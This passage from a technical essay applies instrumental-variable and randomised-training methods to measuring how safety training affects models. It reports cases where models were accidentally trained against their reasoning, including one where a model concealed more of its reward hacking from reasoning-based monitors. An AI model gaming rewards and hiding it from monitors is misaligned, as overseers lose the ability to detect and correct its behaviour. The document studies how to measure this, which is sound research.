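Lee (2026), in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test*, extends the method to instruments that may violate exclusion. The analyst sets the largest direct effect they find believable, and the test keeps a candidate effect if some direct effect within that limit would make it consistent with the data. With one instrument, and ignoring sampling error, the possible effects extend on either side of the Wald ratio by the largest believable direct effect divided by the first stage, which is the bias formula given earlier. Doubts about exclusion therefore widen the interval much more when the instrument is weak. When Lee applied the test to a study of retirement saving with a strong instrument, the new intervals were nearly identical to conventional ones. In a study that used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling, where the instruments were much weaker, the intervals were substantially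 wider and grew faster as Lee allowed larger direct effects.

For OpenAI's accident, both the numerator and the denominator are indistinguishable from zero, so the data are compatible with pressure on reasoning being either harmless or very damaging per unit. The numerator is still useful on its own because it estimates the accident's effect on the monitorability of GPT-5.4 Instant. A company deciding whether to keep a model in service needs that estimate more than the ratio, though its usefulness depends on whether the monitorability score measures the right thing.

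### How the outcome measure changes the sign

A smaller accident had a much clearer effect. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

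Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. An analyst who used those terms to count shortcuts would conclude that the penalty had worked. But by two other measures, the model's behaviour and its monitorability both got worse. Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

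The share of unmentioned hacks is also ambiguous on its own, because the total number of hacks can change. The table shows two ways to reach the same final share, starting from 100 hacks.

| | Start of training | End, if hacking rose by 26% | End, if unmentioned hacks stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | 31 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 20 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | 11 |
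| Share not mentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

In the last column, the penalty eliminates most of the hacks that the model used to discuss and creates no new hidden ones. The share of unmentioned hacks more than triples, even though total hacking falls by more than two-thirds, which most people would call a success. The 26% rise in signs of hacking is evidence against this scenario. If hacks rose in proportion to those signs, as in the middle column, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and the number of openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking terms fell by 61%, so counting them is a poor way to measure how many hacks the model discusses.

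In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so exposing the reasoning probably caused the change in wording. In the passage Cheng quotes, this comparison covers only the wording. Hacking can become more common in any run that rewards it, so part of the 26% rise might have happened without the accident.

An estimate of the effect of safety training therefore needs an outcome that doesn't rely on the text that training put pressure on. Google could see the problem because the solutions themselves contained evidence of hacking. In OpenAI's accident, a general monitorability score may not detect the loss of rare admissions. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its monitorability tests and added results for several earlier models, so outsiders can at least compare models on the same measure, although some tests use private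 data.

### Whether accidents are independent of model and task

An accident can meet the independence condition without being random, but it is far from guaranteed to do so. A software error is in a particular piece of code, which a company uses at a particular time for particular tasks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Comparing these models with other Claude models would mix the effect of the error with the effects of whatever else changed between generations.

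Errors can also depend on the stage of training and the type of task. An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of training, when the model was more capable. Different graders may score different kinds of work, so trajectories scored by an affected grader may differ from the rest even without the error. An analyst could compare trajectories of the same type from the same stage, but this adjustment, like any other, assumes that the records include every relevant difference.

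If a company looks for errors only after it notices strange reasoning, the accidents it discloses will be the ones with large effects, and their average will overstate the effect of a typical accident. OpenAI instead found its exposed reasoning by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector, so discovery did not depend on whether a model had behaved oddly.

The exclusion restriction is also doubtful, because a grader that reads the reasoning may score the answer differently. For instance, it may give less credit for a correct answer when the reasoning shows that the model guessed. The accident then changes the reward for answers as well as for reasoning. Redwood Research points out that rewarding outputs alone can alter a model's reasoning, so this second path could affect monitorability. It also notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. A later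 model without the error may therefore have inherited some of its effects, which would make it a poor comparison.

Pooling accidents from several companies would not solve these problems. Only a handful of models were affected, and Londschien explains that using many weak instruments together pulls the standard estimate further towards the naive one. Extra instruments can also widen the Anderson–Rubin set, or leave it empty if the effects they imply differ too much.

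Rerunning the training with only the error removed keeps the model, tasks and stage of training the same, so it avoids most of the independence problems. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant. But such a rerun is a deliberate experiment, and a single pair of runs is much less informative than random assignment across many runs.

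## Assigning training data at random

Randomly assigning a safety dataset to training runs removes the confounding without an instrument, but every assignment requires training another model. Researchers have tried such designs mostly on small models and on questions other than safety.

### Random subsets of the training data

An early design of this kind was meant for finding the training examples behind a particular prediction. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, point out that retraining without a single example usually changes almost nothing. In one test they planted altered photographs that made an image classifier give a wrong label. Removing a random half of all the training data had no effect on that mistake. They therefore measured what an example adds to random subsets of many sizes:

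average marginal effect of example n = average of (U(S with n added) − U(S))

Here S is a random subset without n, and U(S) is the behaviour of a model trained on S, such as its score for the wrong label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a probability p from a short list of values.
2. Include each training example with probability p, independently of the others.
3. Train a model on the resulting subset and record its behaviour.
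4. After many repetitions, regress the behaviour on which examples each subset contained.

If p is always one half, a separate coin toss decides whether each example is included in a model's training data. Apart from that example, the models trained with it and the models trained without it differ only by chance, so researchers can use the same models to estimate the effect of every example at once. When p varies, the researchers rescale the inclusion variables to keep the coefficients proportional to the effects.

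There are usually far more training examples than models, so an ordinary regression would have no unique solution. Lin, Zhang and colleagues assume that only a few examples matter and use the LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The number of models needed then grows with k × log N, where k is the number of examples that matter and N is the total number. To find 10 planted images among 4,960, they trained about 1,000 models. The method found all 10, and 96% of the images it picked out were planted. With 50 planted images among 50,000, it found just over half using about 12,500 models.

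The assumption that most examples have no effect probably fits safety data badly, since a general habit of refusing may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. But the method also works on groups of examples, such as everything from one website. A developer with 20 safety datasets could toss a coin for each dataset in each run to decide whether to include it, then estimate the 20 effects by ordinary regression without assuming that most are zero. Lin, Zhang and colleagues also reduced the computation needed by fine-tuning an existing model on each subset instead of starting from scratch, and safety fine-tuning already starts from an existing model.

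### Editing the data and retraining

A researcher who already suspects particular documents of causing a behaviour needs fewer training runs. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for testing such a suspicion with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer has released the training data and many checkpoints. They select test questions where the model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that might be responsible, edit or replace them, and retrain from the last checkpoint before the model saw them. The order of the data and the training settings stay the same. This is not random assignment, because the researchers choose the edits. But every run starts from the same checkpoint, so differences between starting models cannot confound the result.

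Their first case study tested whether a model learns a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both names. Replacing these documents for a set of newly learned facts changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the data and lowered accuracy on those facts. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer, so these documents were only part of the cause. Replacing every document that mentioned either name removed the learning completely, but this was 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the edits probably did not just make the model worse overall. In the second study, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the model's gender bias decreased.

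The third study used multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. The researchers found relevant documents by keywords or by embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and replaced 1,000 per question. The table gives accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

| Model and test | Unchanged data | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
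|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The first column is below 100% even though Nadkarni and colleagues had selected questions that the model answered correctly at that point in training. Repeating the training on the same data lowered the score by 10 to 22 points, partly because some of the original answers were right by luck. Comparing the edited runs with the original checkpoint would have counted this loss as an effect of the edit, so the researchers also retrained on the unchanged data. They repeated each condition three to five times because even identical reruns gave different results, which they attribute to the way training is spread across several processors.

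### How much noise retraining adds

Data attribution methods try to avoid most of this retraining by predicting, from a trained model, how its outputs would change with different data. The standard check on such a method is itself a randomised experiment. Researchers retrain on many random subsets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how training noise distorts this check. They write the output of one run as

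f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

where F(S) is the average output over all possible runs on subset S, ξ stands for random choices such as the order of the data, and ε is the noise those choices add. Let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of F across subsets. With R runs per subset, the observed correlation is

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

For an image classifier, the median λ was 3.43, meaning the variance from noise was more than three times the variance from the data. With that much noise, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.24 with one run per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty. Adding more subsets would not correct this underestimate. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, λ was 0.39, and the same correlation would appear as 0.48 with five runs per subset.

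Two runs on each subset are enough to estimate the noise variance and subtract it. This reproduced the usual five-run score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. For the image classifier, a separate correction for a bias that arises when there are few subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 had been without it. Checking these savings required training 12,000 image classifiers and fine-tuning 8,000 copies of GPT-2.

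These corrections apply to a correlation that noise has shrunk. They would not make an estimate of a safety set's average effect more precise; a developer needs more runs to do that.

### Why the training run is the unit

Vary and colleagues note that a model's answers to all test questions share the noise of its training run. If the run happens to produce an unusually compliant model, that model will be too compliant on many prompts, and averaging over more prompts will not remove the error. Testing two models on ten thousand prompts therefore gives only two independent units for estimating the effect of training.

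Run-to-run differences in safety can be large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instruction data five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model carried out ranged from 73% to 82%. Some behaviours can also vary more than others. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same recipe. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so it did nothing to keep the rate of admitting failure stable.

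Results also vary by seed in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three seeds for fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, a bigger gap than any change of data or recipe produced in the study.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of error. For a comparison of harm rates, with n runs in each group and m prompts per run, their result becomes

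variance of the difference = (2/n) × (variance between runs + variance within a run / m).

Suppose the harm rate is about 20% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is modest compared with the 9-point range that Fraser and colleagues observed among five seeds. A single answer is either harmful or not, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 1,600 in squared percentage points.

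| Runs per group | Prompts per run | Answers in total | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4.28 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 4.25 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.46 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1.35 points |

With one run per group, using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the same 20,000 answers over 20 models instead of two cuts it by two-thirds. Treating the two models' 20,000 answers as independent observations would give a standard error of 0.57 points and make a difference of 5 points look overwhelming, although that difference is little more than one correct standard error.

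An analyst with two models, one trained on each recipe, cannot estimate how much results vary between runs of the same recipe. With only one seed, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) had to estimate this noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most of the true effects were zero, and got 0.0102 nats. Repeated runs later gave 0.0036 nats. Extra checkpoints from one run do not show the variation between runs either, because they are repeated measurements of the same unit.

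Showing that safety training has no side effects takes even more runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of establishing that the true difference was below 0.01. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

Randomising examples within one run takes much less compute but, like the cutoff design, misses any effect that all of the model's answers share. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run. To check that these had not changed the model's general performance, they compared it with one model trained without the experiments, which gave them a sample of two models for that question.

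### When runs do not follow their assignment

A developer who can randomise an instrument can usually randomise the training itself, so the instrument may seem pointless. If every run follows its assignment, the objection is right. Let Z now stand for assignment to the safety set. With perfect compliance D always equals Z, so the first stage is 1 and the Wald ratio becomes

(average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0) / (1 − 0).

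This is the difference in means. Every run is a complier, so the difference also estimates the average effect over all runs, and the developer needs no other method.

In practice, engineers may override an assignment, or an automatic filter may remove part of the data. Suppose the invented company does 200 new runs, half from risky bases and half from calm ones, and randomly assigns half of each type to the safety set. Engineers then drop the set from some assigned runs, mostly calm ones, and add it to some unassigned runs, mostly risky ones, so that 90% of assigned risky runs and 70% of assigned calm runs use it, compared with 30% of unassigned risky runs and 10% of unassigned calm runs. The harm rates are the same as before, so the true average effect is −12.5 points.

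| Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Runs that used the set against runs that did not | −8.0 points |
| The same, leaving out runs that broke their assignment | −9.7 points |
| Assigned runs against unassigned runs | −7.5 points |
| Wald ratio, −7.5/0.6 | −12.5 points |

The first two comparisons are confounded by the engineers' judgement, which the random draw was supposed to exclude. The third is unconfounded, but it measures the effect of assigning the set when staff can overrule the assignment. The Wald ratio recovers the effect of using the set among compliers, provided that exclusion and the no-defiers condition hold. This effect matches the average over all runs here because 60% of both risky and calm runs are compliers. Overrides also raise the estimate's standard error to about 2.8 points, compared with 1.7 if every run had followed its assignment.

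Near-duplicates cause a less visible kind of non-compliance. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), even aggressive removal of duplicates leaves reworded copies in pretraining data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. That fell to about 1% when the filter also removed text that partly overlapped with the passages. Some of the remaining completions came from near-copies, and others from passages simple enough to guess, such as counting sequences.

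A run recorded as unassigned (D = 0) may still receive some of the safety material, for example as paraphrases in the general data. If those paraphrases give each unassigned run a fifth of the safety set's effect, assignment changes the real exposure by only 0.8, and the difference in means understates the effect of the whole set by a fifth. To correct this, the developer would have to measure how much similar material each run contained and assume that the effect is proportional to the amount.

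A run that stops early but yields a usable model has received part of the training, and the developer can record how much. A run that crashes may leave no model to test, and an instrument cannot supply the missing outcome. Dropping runs with no model can bias the estimate if the safety set affects which runs crash. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) handles a similar problem with bounds. When a run does not reach a target level of performance within its budget, the paper treats the amount of training used in that run as a lower bound on the amount required. For harm rates, the developer can replace each missing result with 0% and then with 100% to get the lowest and highest possible averages. If 5% of the assigned runs have no result, these averages differ by 5 percentage points, and dividing by a first stage of 0.6 widens the range to more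 than 8.

### When the treatment has many parts

Even when safety datasets are assigned perfectly at random, it remains unclear exactly what the treatment was, because a dataset changes the topics a model sees and the tone and length of its answers all at once. An analyst might still want to summarise the dataset as one number, such as the number of refusals it contains, in thousands, to estimate the effect of each additional thousand.

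This can violate exclusion. Suppose each thousand refusals lowers the harm rate by 2 points, and a more cautious tone lowers it by another 3. A random flag adds 2,000 refusals and also makes the tone more cautious, so the harm rate falls by 7 points. Dividing by the first stage, which is 2 thousand refusals, gives an estimate of 3.5 points per thousand, when the true effect is 2. The extra 1.5 is the effect of tone divided by the first stage, as in the earlier formula for bias. A developer who used this estimate and added another 2,000 refusals in a neutral tone would expect the harm rate to fall by 7 points, but it would fall by only 4.

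The simplest remedy is to define the treatment as the whole dataset, which a run either gets or does not get. Tone is then part of the treatment, so the exclusion restriction holds. The estimate of −7 points is correct for that dataset, which is enough for a company that plans to use it again, but it does not measure the effect of a dataset with a different mixture.

Researchers often summarize a complicated treatment with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Because this method does not use the instrument, it may discard a feature that the instrument changes and that affects the outcome. For example, if datasets differ most in length but the flag mainly changes tone, a summary based on length would leave out the relevant feature. Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis (2025) propose a remedy in *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental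 Variable Regression*.

Their method looks for the directions in which the instruments move the treatment. In the linear version, X is a long list of measured features of each dataset and Z is the list of instruments:

D = A × Z + U

X = B × D + V

D is the part of the treatment that the instruments shift, U contains the confounders, and V is the variation unrelated to the instruments. Regressing X on Z estimates B × A, and so shows which combinations of features the instruments change. The analyst describes each dataset by its position along those combinations, then uses Z as the instrument for that description. A second version of the method replaces the linear equations with a neural network.

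Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis tested this on simulated data by using the estimates to choose a change in treatment and measuring how much the outcome improved. With 100 features, four instruments and correlated confounders, the average improvement was 4.1, compared with 2.4 after principal component analysis. The standard deviation across simulations was about 3.6 for both methods. When the hidden factors were independent, the two methods performed about equally well. In a nonlinear simulation, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.13 with principal component analysis, compared with about 3.5 with the linear method and 4.9 to 6.5 with the full neural network version. Each simulation had 10,000 observations, and a developer is likely to have far fewer training runs.

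The method also cannot separate more parts of a treatment than there are instruments. A single flag changes topic, tone and length together in a fixed mixture, so no analysis of that flag can separate their effects. The combinations that the method finds may not match any named property. A researcher can learn from them how to change the whole mixture to reduce harm without learning how much of the reduction comes from tone.

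A developer who wants to measure the separate effects of topic mix, tone and length should randomise each one separately. Two topic mixes, two tones and two lengths make eight versions of the dataset, and with equal numbers of runs on each version, every run contributes to all three comparisons. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* uses a similar design for other training choices, with 16 configurations and two seeds each. Because each comparison uses all 32 runs, the standard error of an effect is about 0.0013 nats, roughly a third of the noise in a single run. That figure assumes errors are independent between runs, which is uncertain because the configurations share some of their data.

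## Safety scores and the assumptions behind individual counterfactuals

Someone investigating a particular model may want to know how it would have scored on a safety test without its safety training. Average effects do not answer this question, because it asks for an individual counterfactual. The scores here are continuous, such as the share of harmful requests a model carries out, and a higher score means more harm. Yes-or-no outcomes raise further problems.

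### The linear counterfactual

The simplest model of a score is

Y = a + b × D + U

Here D is the amount of safety training, b is the effect of one unit of it, and U is everything else about the run that affects its score, including the base model and chance events in training. D and U may be correlated because engineers give risky models more safety data, but with an instrument, the Wald ratio still recovers b.

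Braun, Peña and Daoud (2025), in *Flow IV*, describe how to get from b to a counterfactual in three steps that go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The analyst works out U from the observed training and score, changes D to some other value d, and calculates the new score with the same U. In the linear model, a and U cancel, which leaves

counterfactual score = observed score + b × (d − D).

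If every thousand safety examples lower the harm rate by 2 points, a model that trained on 5,000 of them and scored 12% would have scored 22% without them.

This formula requires b to be the same for every run, although U need not be normally distributed. In the invented example, b varies because the safety set lowers harm by 20 points in a risky run and 5 in a calm one. The Wald ratio is −11.4 points, which is the correct average effect for compliers but not the effect in any individual run. For a trained risky model that scored 20%, the formula therefore gives 31.4% without the set instead of 40%. For a trained calm model that scored 5%, it gives 16.4% instead of 10%. For an untrained calm model that scored 10%, it gives −1.4% with the set, which is impossible.

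### Where normal noise matters

The assumption of normal noise matters when an analyst wants to extrapolate beyond compliers. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (Han and Xu, 2025) describes such extrapolation as crucial for policy analysis.

Suppose each run in the invented example has a hidden variable V with a standard normal distribution, and a run uses the safety set when V is below a threshold c. The scheduling flag raises c from −0.39 to 0.52, which raises use of the set from 35% of runs to 70%. If V and the two potential harm rates are jointly normal, the average harm rate with the set is a straight line in V, and so is the average without it. The average V among runs below the threshold is

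−φ(c)/Φ(c)

where φ is the height of the normal curve at c and Φ is the proportion of the curve below it. A similar formula gives the average V above the threshold. The analyst can then fit one line through the average harm rates of trained runs with the flag off and on, and another through those of untrained runs.

| | True value | Estimate assuming normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers' harm rate without the set | 35.7% | 30.9% |
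| Never-takers' harm rate with the set | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Average effect over all runs | −12.5 points | −11.5 points |

Nobody observes an always-taker without the set or a never-taker with it. Assuming normality reduces the earlier interval for the average effect, −37 to +28 points, to a single number, which here is barely better than the Wald ratio. The estimate is off because there are only two types of base model, so the true averages do not follow straight lines in V. A line can always fit two points exactly, so the analyst can't tell from the four averages that the lines are wrong.

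The Wald ratio needs no such assumption, and neither does its usual confidence interval when the instrument is strong and there are many runs.

### Two explanations of the same experiment

Now suppose that scores are in standardised units, that U is standard normal and that an untrained model scores U. Consider two possible effects of safety training:

order-preserving: trained score = U − 1

order-reversing: trained score = −U − 1

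A normal curve centred on zero is symmetric, so −U has the same distribution as U. A randomised experiment of any size would therefore produce the same results in both cases.

| | Order-preserving | Order-reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained scores in the experiment | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Trained scores in the experiment | mean −1, standard deviation 1 | mean −1, standard deviation 1 |
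| A model that scored 2 untrained, if trained | 1 | −3 |
| A model that scored 1 trained, if untrained | 2 | −2 |
| Share of models that training makes more harmful | 0% | 31% |

Knowing that the noise is exactly normal does not help, because it is normal in both cases. There are also many possibilities in between. If W is a second standard normal variable, independent of U, then for any r between −1 and 1

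trained score = r × U + √(1 − r²) × W − 1

gives the same experimental results. A model that scored 2 untrained would then score 2r − 1 on average if trained, which can be anything from −3 to 1.

The problem also arises when the noise is uniform rather than normal. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) gives an example in which two models fit the same data, but for a unit with outcome v, one gives a counterfactual of v + 1 and the other gives −v.

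Rank invariance settles the matter by assuming that units keep their order with and without training. The analyst finds the model's percentile among untrained scores and reads off the trained score at that percentile:

counterfactual trained score = Q₁(F₀(y))

F₀(y) is the proportion of untrained scores at or below y, and Q₁ converts a proportion into the corresponding trained score. An untrained score of 2 is higher than 97.7% of untrained scores, so it maps to the trained score at the same percentile, which is 1. This mapping works for any continuous distribution. The linear formula is the special case in which training shifts every score by the same amount.

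A measurement taken before safety training can rule out some alternatives. Suppose a risk rating of the base model has a correlation of 0.8 with untrained scores. Its correlation with trained scores would be 0.8 if training preserved the order and −0.8 if training reversed it, and an experiment can show which it is. If it is 0.8, the correlation r between a model's two potential scores must lie between 0.28 and 1. Under joint normality, a model that scored 2 untrained would then score between −0.44 and 1 on average if trained. A rating that predicted both scores better would narrow this range further.

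### What an instrument adds

A randomised experiment reveals the distribution of scores with and without training. When engineers choose which runs to train, those distributions are hidden too. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an instrument can still identify individual counterfactuals when the instrument and the training each take a limited number of values and the outcome is a single number. Their theorem has five conditions:

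- The instrument meets the independence and exclusion conditions.
- At every level of training, more noise means a higher score. (It may instead mean a lower score, but then it must do so at every level.) The function that turns noise into scores, and its inverse, must also be smooth enough to differentiate twice.
- The distribution of scores is smooth for every combination of instrument and training.
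- Every value of the noise can occur with every level of training. This fails if engineers always use the safety set on the riskiest runs.
- The instrument has enough influence on training at every value of the noise.

The last condition can be stated exactly using a table with one row for each value of the instrument and one column for each level of training. Each entry is the probability of that level of training, given that value of the instrument and a particular value of the noise. The determinant of this table must stay away from zero for every value of the noise, so the instrument needs at least as many values as the treatment. An on-off flag can be enough to compare runs with and without the safety set, but not to compare runs with none, half and all of it.

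For a two-by-two matrix, the determinant is, apart from its sign, the first stage among runs with a given value of the noise. The condition therefore allows some defiers, as long as they do not cancel out the compliers at any value of the noise. It is stricter than ordinary relevance, which requires only that the average first stage be nonzero. In the earlier example of defiers, the flag moved calm and risky runs in opposite directions. If the noise varied continuously from calm to risky, the first stage would have to pass through zero somewhere, and the condition would fail.

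Any two models that satisfy all five conditions and reproduce the data give the same counterfactual for every unit, including always-takers and never-takers. The theorem does not recover the noise itself. One analyst could describe the noise as a normal variable and another as a rank between 0 and 1, and both would get the same counterfactual, because each uses the same description to infer the noise and to compute the counterfactual from it. The second condition excludes the order-reversing explanation by assuming rank invariance.

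Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested the method on simulated video streaming. The treatment was the picture quality chosen for each few-second segment of video, the outcome was download speed, and the hidden noise was the capacity of the network link. The instrument was a random choice among ten algorithms for selecting quality. The method's mean squared error was 10% that of a standard simulator, which assumes that quality does not affect speed. Rank invariance is easy to defend here, because a link with more capacity gives faster downloads at any quality. No comparable fact shows that the most harmful of several models would remain the most harmful after safety training.

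### Flow IV

Flow IV extends this approach to continuous treatments, such as the number of safety examples, and to outcomes with several parts. Braun and colleagues make two assumptions besides the usual conditions for an instrument. One, which they call a "strong IV", is that every level of treatment that ever occurs can occur at every value of the instrument. This is not the same as a large first stage.

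Their other assumption is triangular monotonicity. Under this assumption, the parts of the outcome have a known order and each has its own noise. The first part depends on the treatment and its own noise, the second on the treatment, its own noise and the first part's noise, and so on. Each part must be strictly monotone in its own noise.

Let f be the true function that turns treatment a and noise into outcomes. Their theorem concerns any other function g that has the same triangular structure, uses noise independent of the instrument, and reproduces the joint distribution of instrument, treatment and outcome. It concludes that

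g(a, noise) = f(a, ψ(noise))

where ψ is an invertible relabelling of the noise that does not depend on a. The relabelling cancels as before, so g gives the correct counterfactuals.

The stated assumptions need strengthening in two respects. Invertibility does not determine whether the outcome rises or falls with U, since U − 1 and −U − 1 are both invertible, although Braun and colleagues describe it as equivalent to triangular monotonicity when there is only one outcome. The direction must also be the same at every level of treatment, as Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say explicitly.

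The instrument must also change every part of a treatment that has several parts. Suppose a score is the sum of the effects of refusals, tone and noise, and a random flag changes the number of refusals but not the tone. A model in which tone has no effect and its contribution is part of the noise would fit the data equally well. The assumptions as stated do not rule out that model, so the theorem needs something like the determinant condition.

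The method learns g with normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks that turn simple random noise into realistic data and back again:

1. Draw standard normal noise for the instrument, the treatment and the outcome. An extra flow makes the last two dependent, which represents confounding.
2. Use one flow to produce the instrument, another to produce the treatment from the instrument and its noise, and a third to produce the outcome from the treatment and its noise.
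3. Adjust all the flows to make the observed records as likely as possible.
4. To get a counterfactual, run the outcome flow backwards to find a unit's noise, change the treatment, and run the flow forwards.

The first step uses normal noise only for convenience. A flexible flow can transform it into any continuous distribution, and the theorem holds whatever the noise is. Monotonicity, however, is a substantive assumption. If safety training reversed the order of models, a flow that can only increase with the noise would still learn U − 1, which would fit the data perfectly but give the wrong counterfactual for almost every model.

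Braun and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true counterfactuals. Flow IV outperformed rival methods most when the treatment multiplied the noise, because those methods assume that noise is simply added. In another simulation the outcome was 0.6 × (A + U)², where A is the treatment. A unit with A = 1 and an outcome of 5.4 could have U = 2 or U = −4, so with A = 0 its outcome would be either 2.4 or 9.6. The data don't determine which is correct, though Flow IV still had smaller errors than the other methods.

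They also tested Flow IV on images of handwritten digits, where the treatment was brightness and higher digits tended to be brighter. When used to change the brightness of a 4, a model that ignored the instrument also changed the digit. Flow IV kept the 4, and its mean squared error across images was 0.0020, compared with 0.0149 for the other model. The theorem does not cover this test because the network did not enforce the triangular structure.

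A reanalysis of Chinese aid to African regions shows what Flow IV adds on real data. The instrument was Chinese steel production, and the outcome was night-time light, a proxy for economic development. The original linear analysis found a small positive effect of aid. The Flow IV results were mostly compatible with that finding but did not rule out zero effect. Flow IV also made predictions for single regions, such as one with an aid level of −0.06 and a light level of 0.12, both on logarithmic scales. It predicted that this region would have had a light level of 0.16 if its aid level had been 0. Nobody can check this prediction, which assumes that the region would have kept its rank.

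### Several safety scores at once

Braun and colleagues motivate triangular structure with outcomes that unfold over time and so have a natural order. Developers usually run many safety tests, which have no natural order, so the analyst must choose an order, and that choice can change the counterfactual.

Suppose untrained models' scores on two tests are independent and standard normal. Training leaves each score's mean and spread unchanged but gives the two scores a correlation of 0.6. An untrained model scored 2 on the first test and 0 on the second.

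| Assumption | First test, if trained | Second test, if trained |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, first test comes first | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Triangular, second test comes first | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport from standard normal noise | 1.90 | 0.63 |

All three rows are consistent with the same experimental data. The last row uses an approach from *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025). Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. This extends rank preservation to several dimensions without choosing an arbitrary order for them. The paper's main analysis assumes no hidden confounding. The choice of noise distribution can also affect the answer, because going from one distribution to another through normal noise does not always give the same result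 as going through some other noise. The assumption of normal noise therefore matters more here than in Flow IV.

### Rank similarity and weaker assumptions

A less demanding alternative to rank invariance is rank similarity, which lets individual units change rank by chance. Kook and Pfister (2024), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Distributional Causal Effects*, define it for units that share the same hidden confounders. Among those units, ranks must have the same distribution with and without the treatment. Take H as the riskiness of a base model and N as luck in training, both standard normal and independent. One of their examples then becomes

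untrained score = H − N

trained score = H + N − 1

For a given H, good and bad luck are equally likely in both cases, so rank similarity holds. But H − N and H + N are independent, so a model's untrained score doesn't help predict what its trained score would have been. If a model scored 2 untrained, its trained score would be 1 under rank invariance, but it would actually be −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

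Kook and Pfister prove that rank similarity and a suitable instrument are enough to identify the full distribution of scores with and without treatment, for all units. This would give a regulator the average effect over all runs, which the Wald ratio could not provide, but not the effect on any single model. The theorem requires a stronger form of relevance. In one of their examples, with two hidden groups, the instrument only has to change treatment by different amounts in each group. The scheduling flag would meet this condition, since it raises use of the safety set by 30 points among risky runs and 40 among calm ones.

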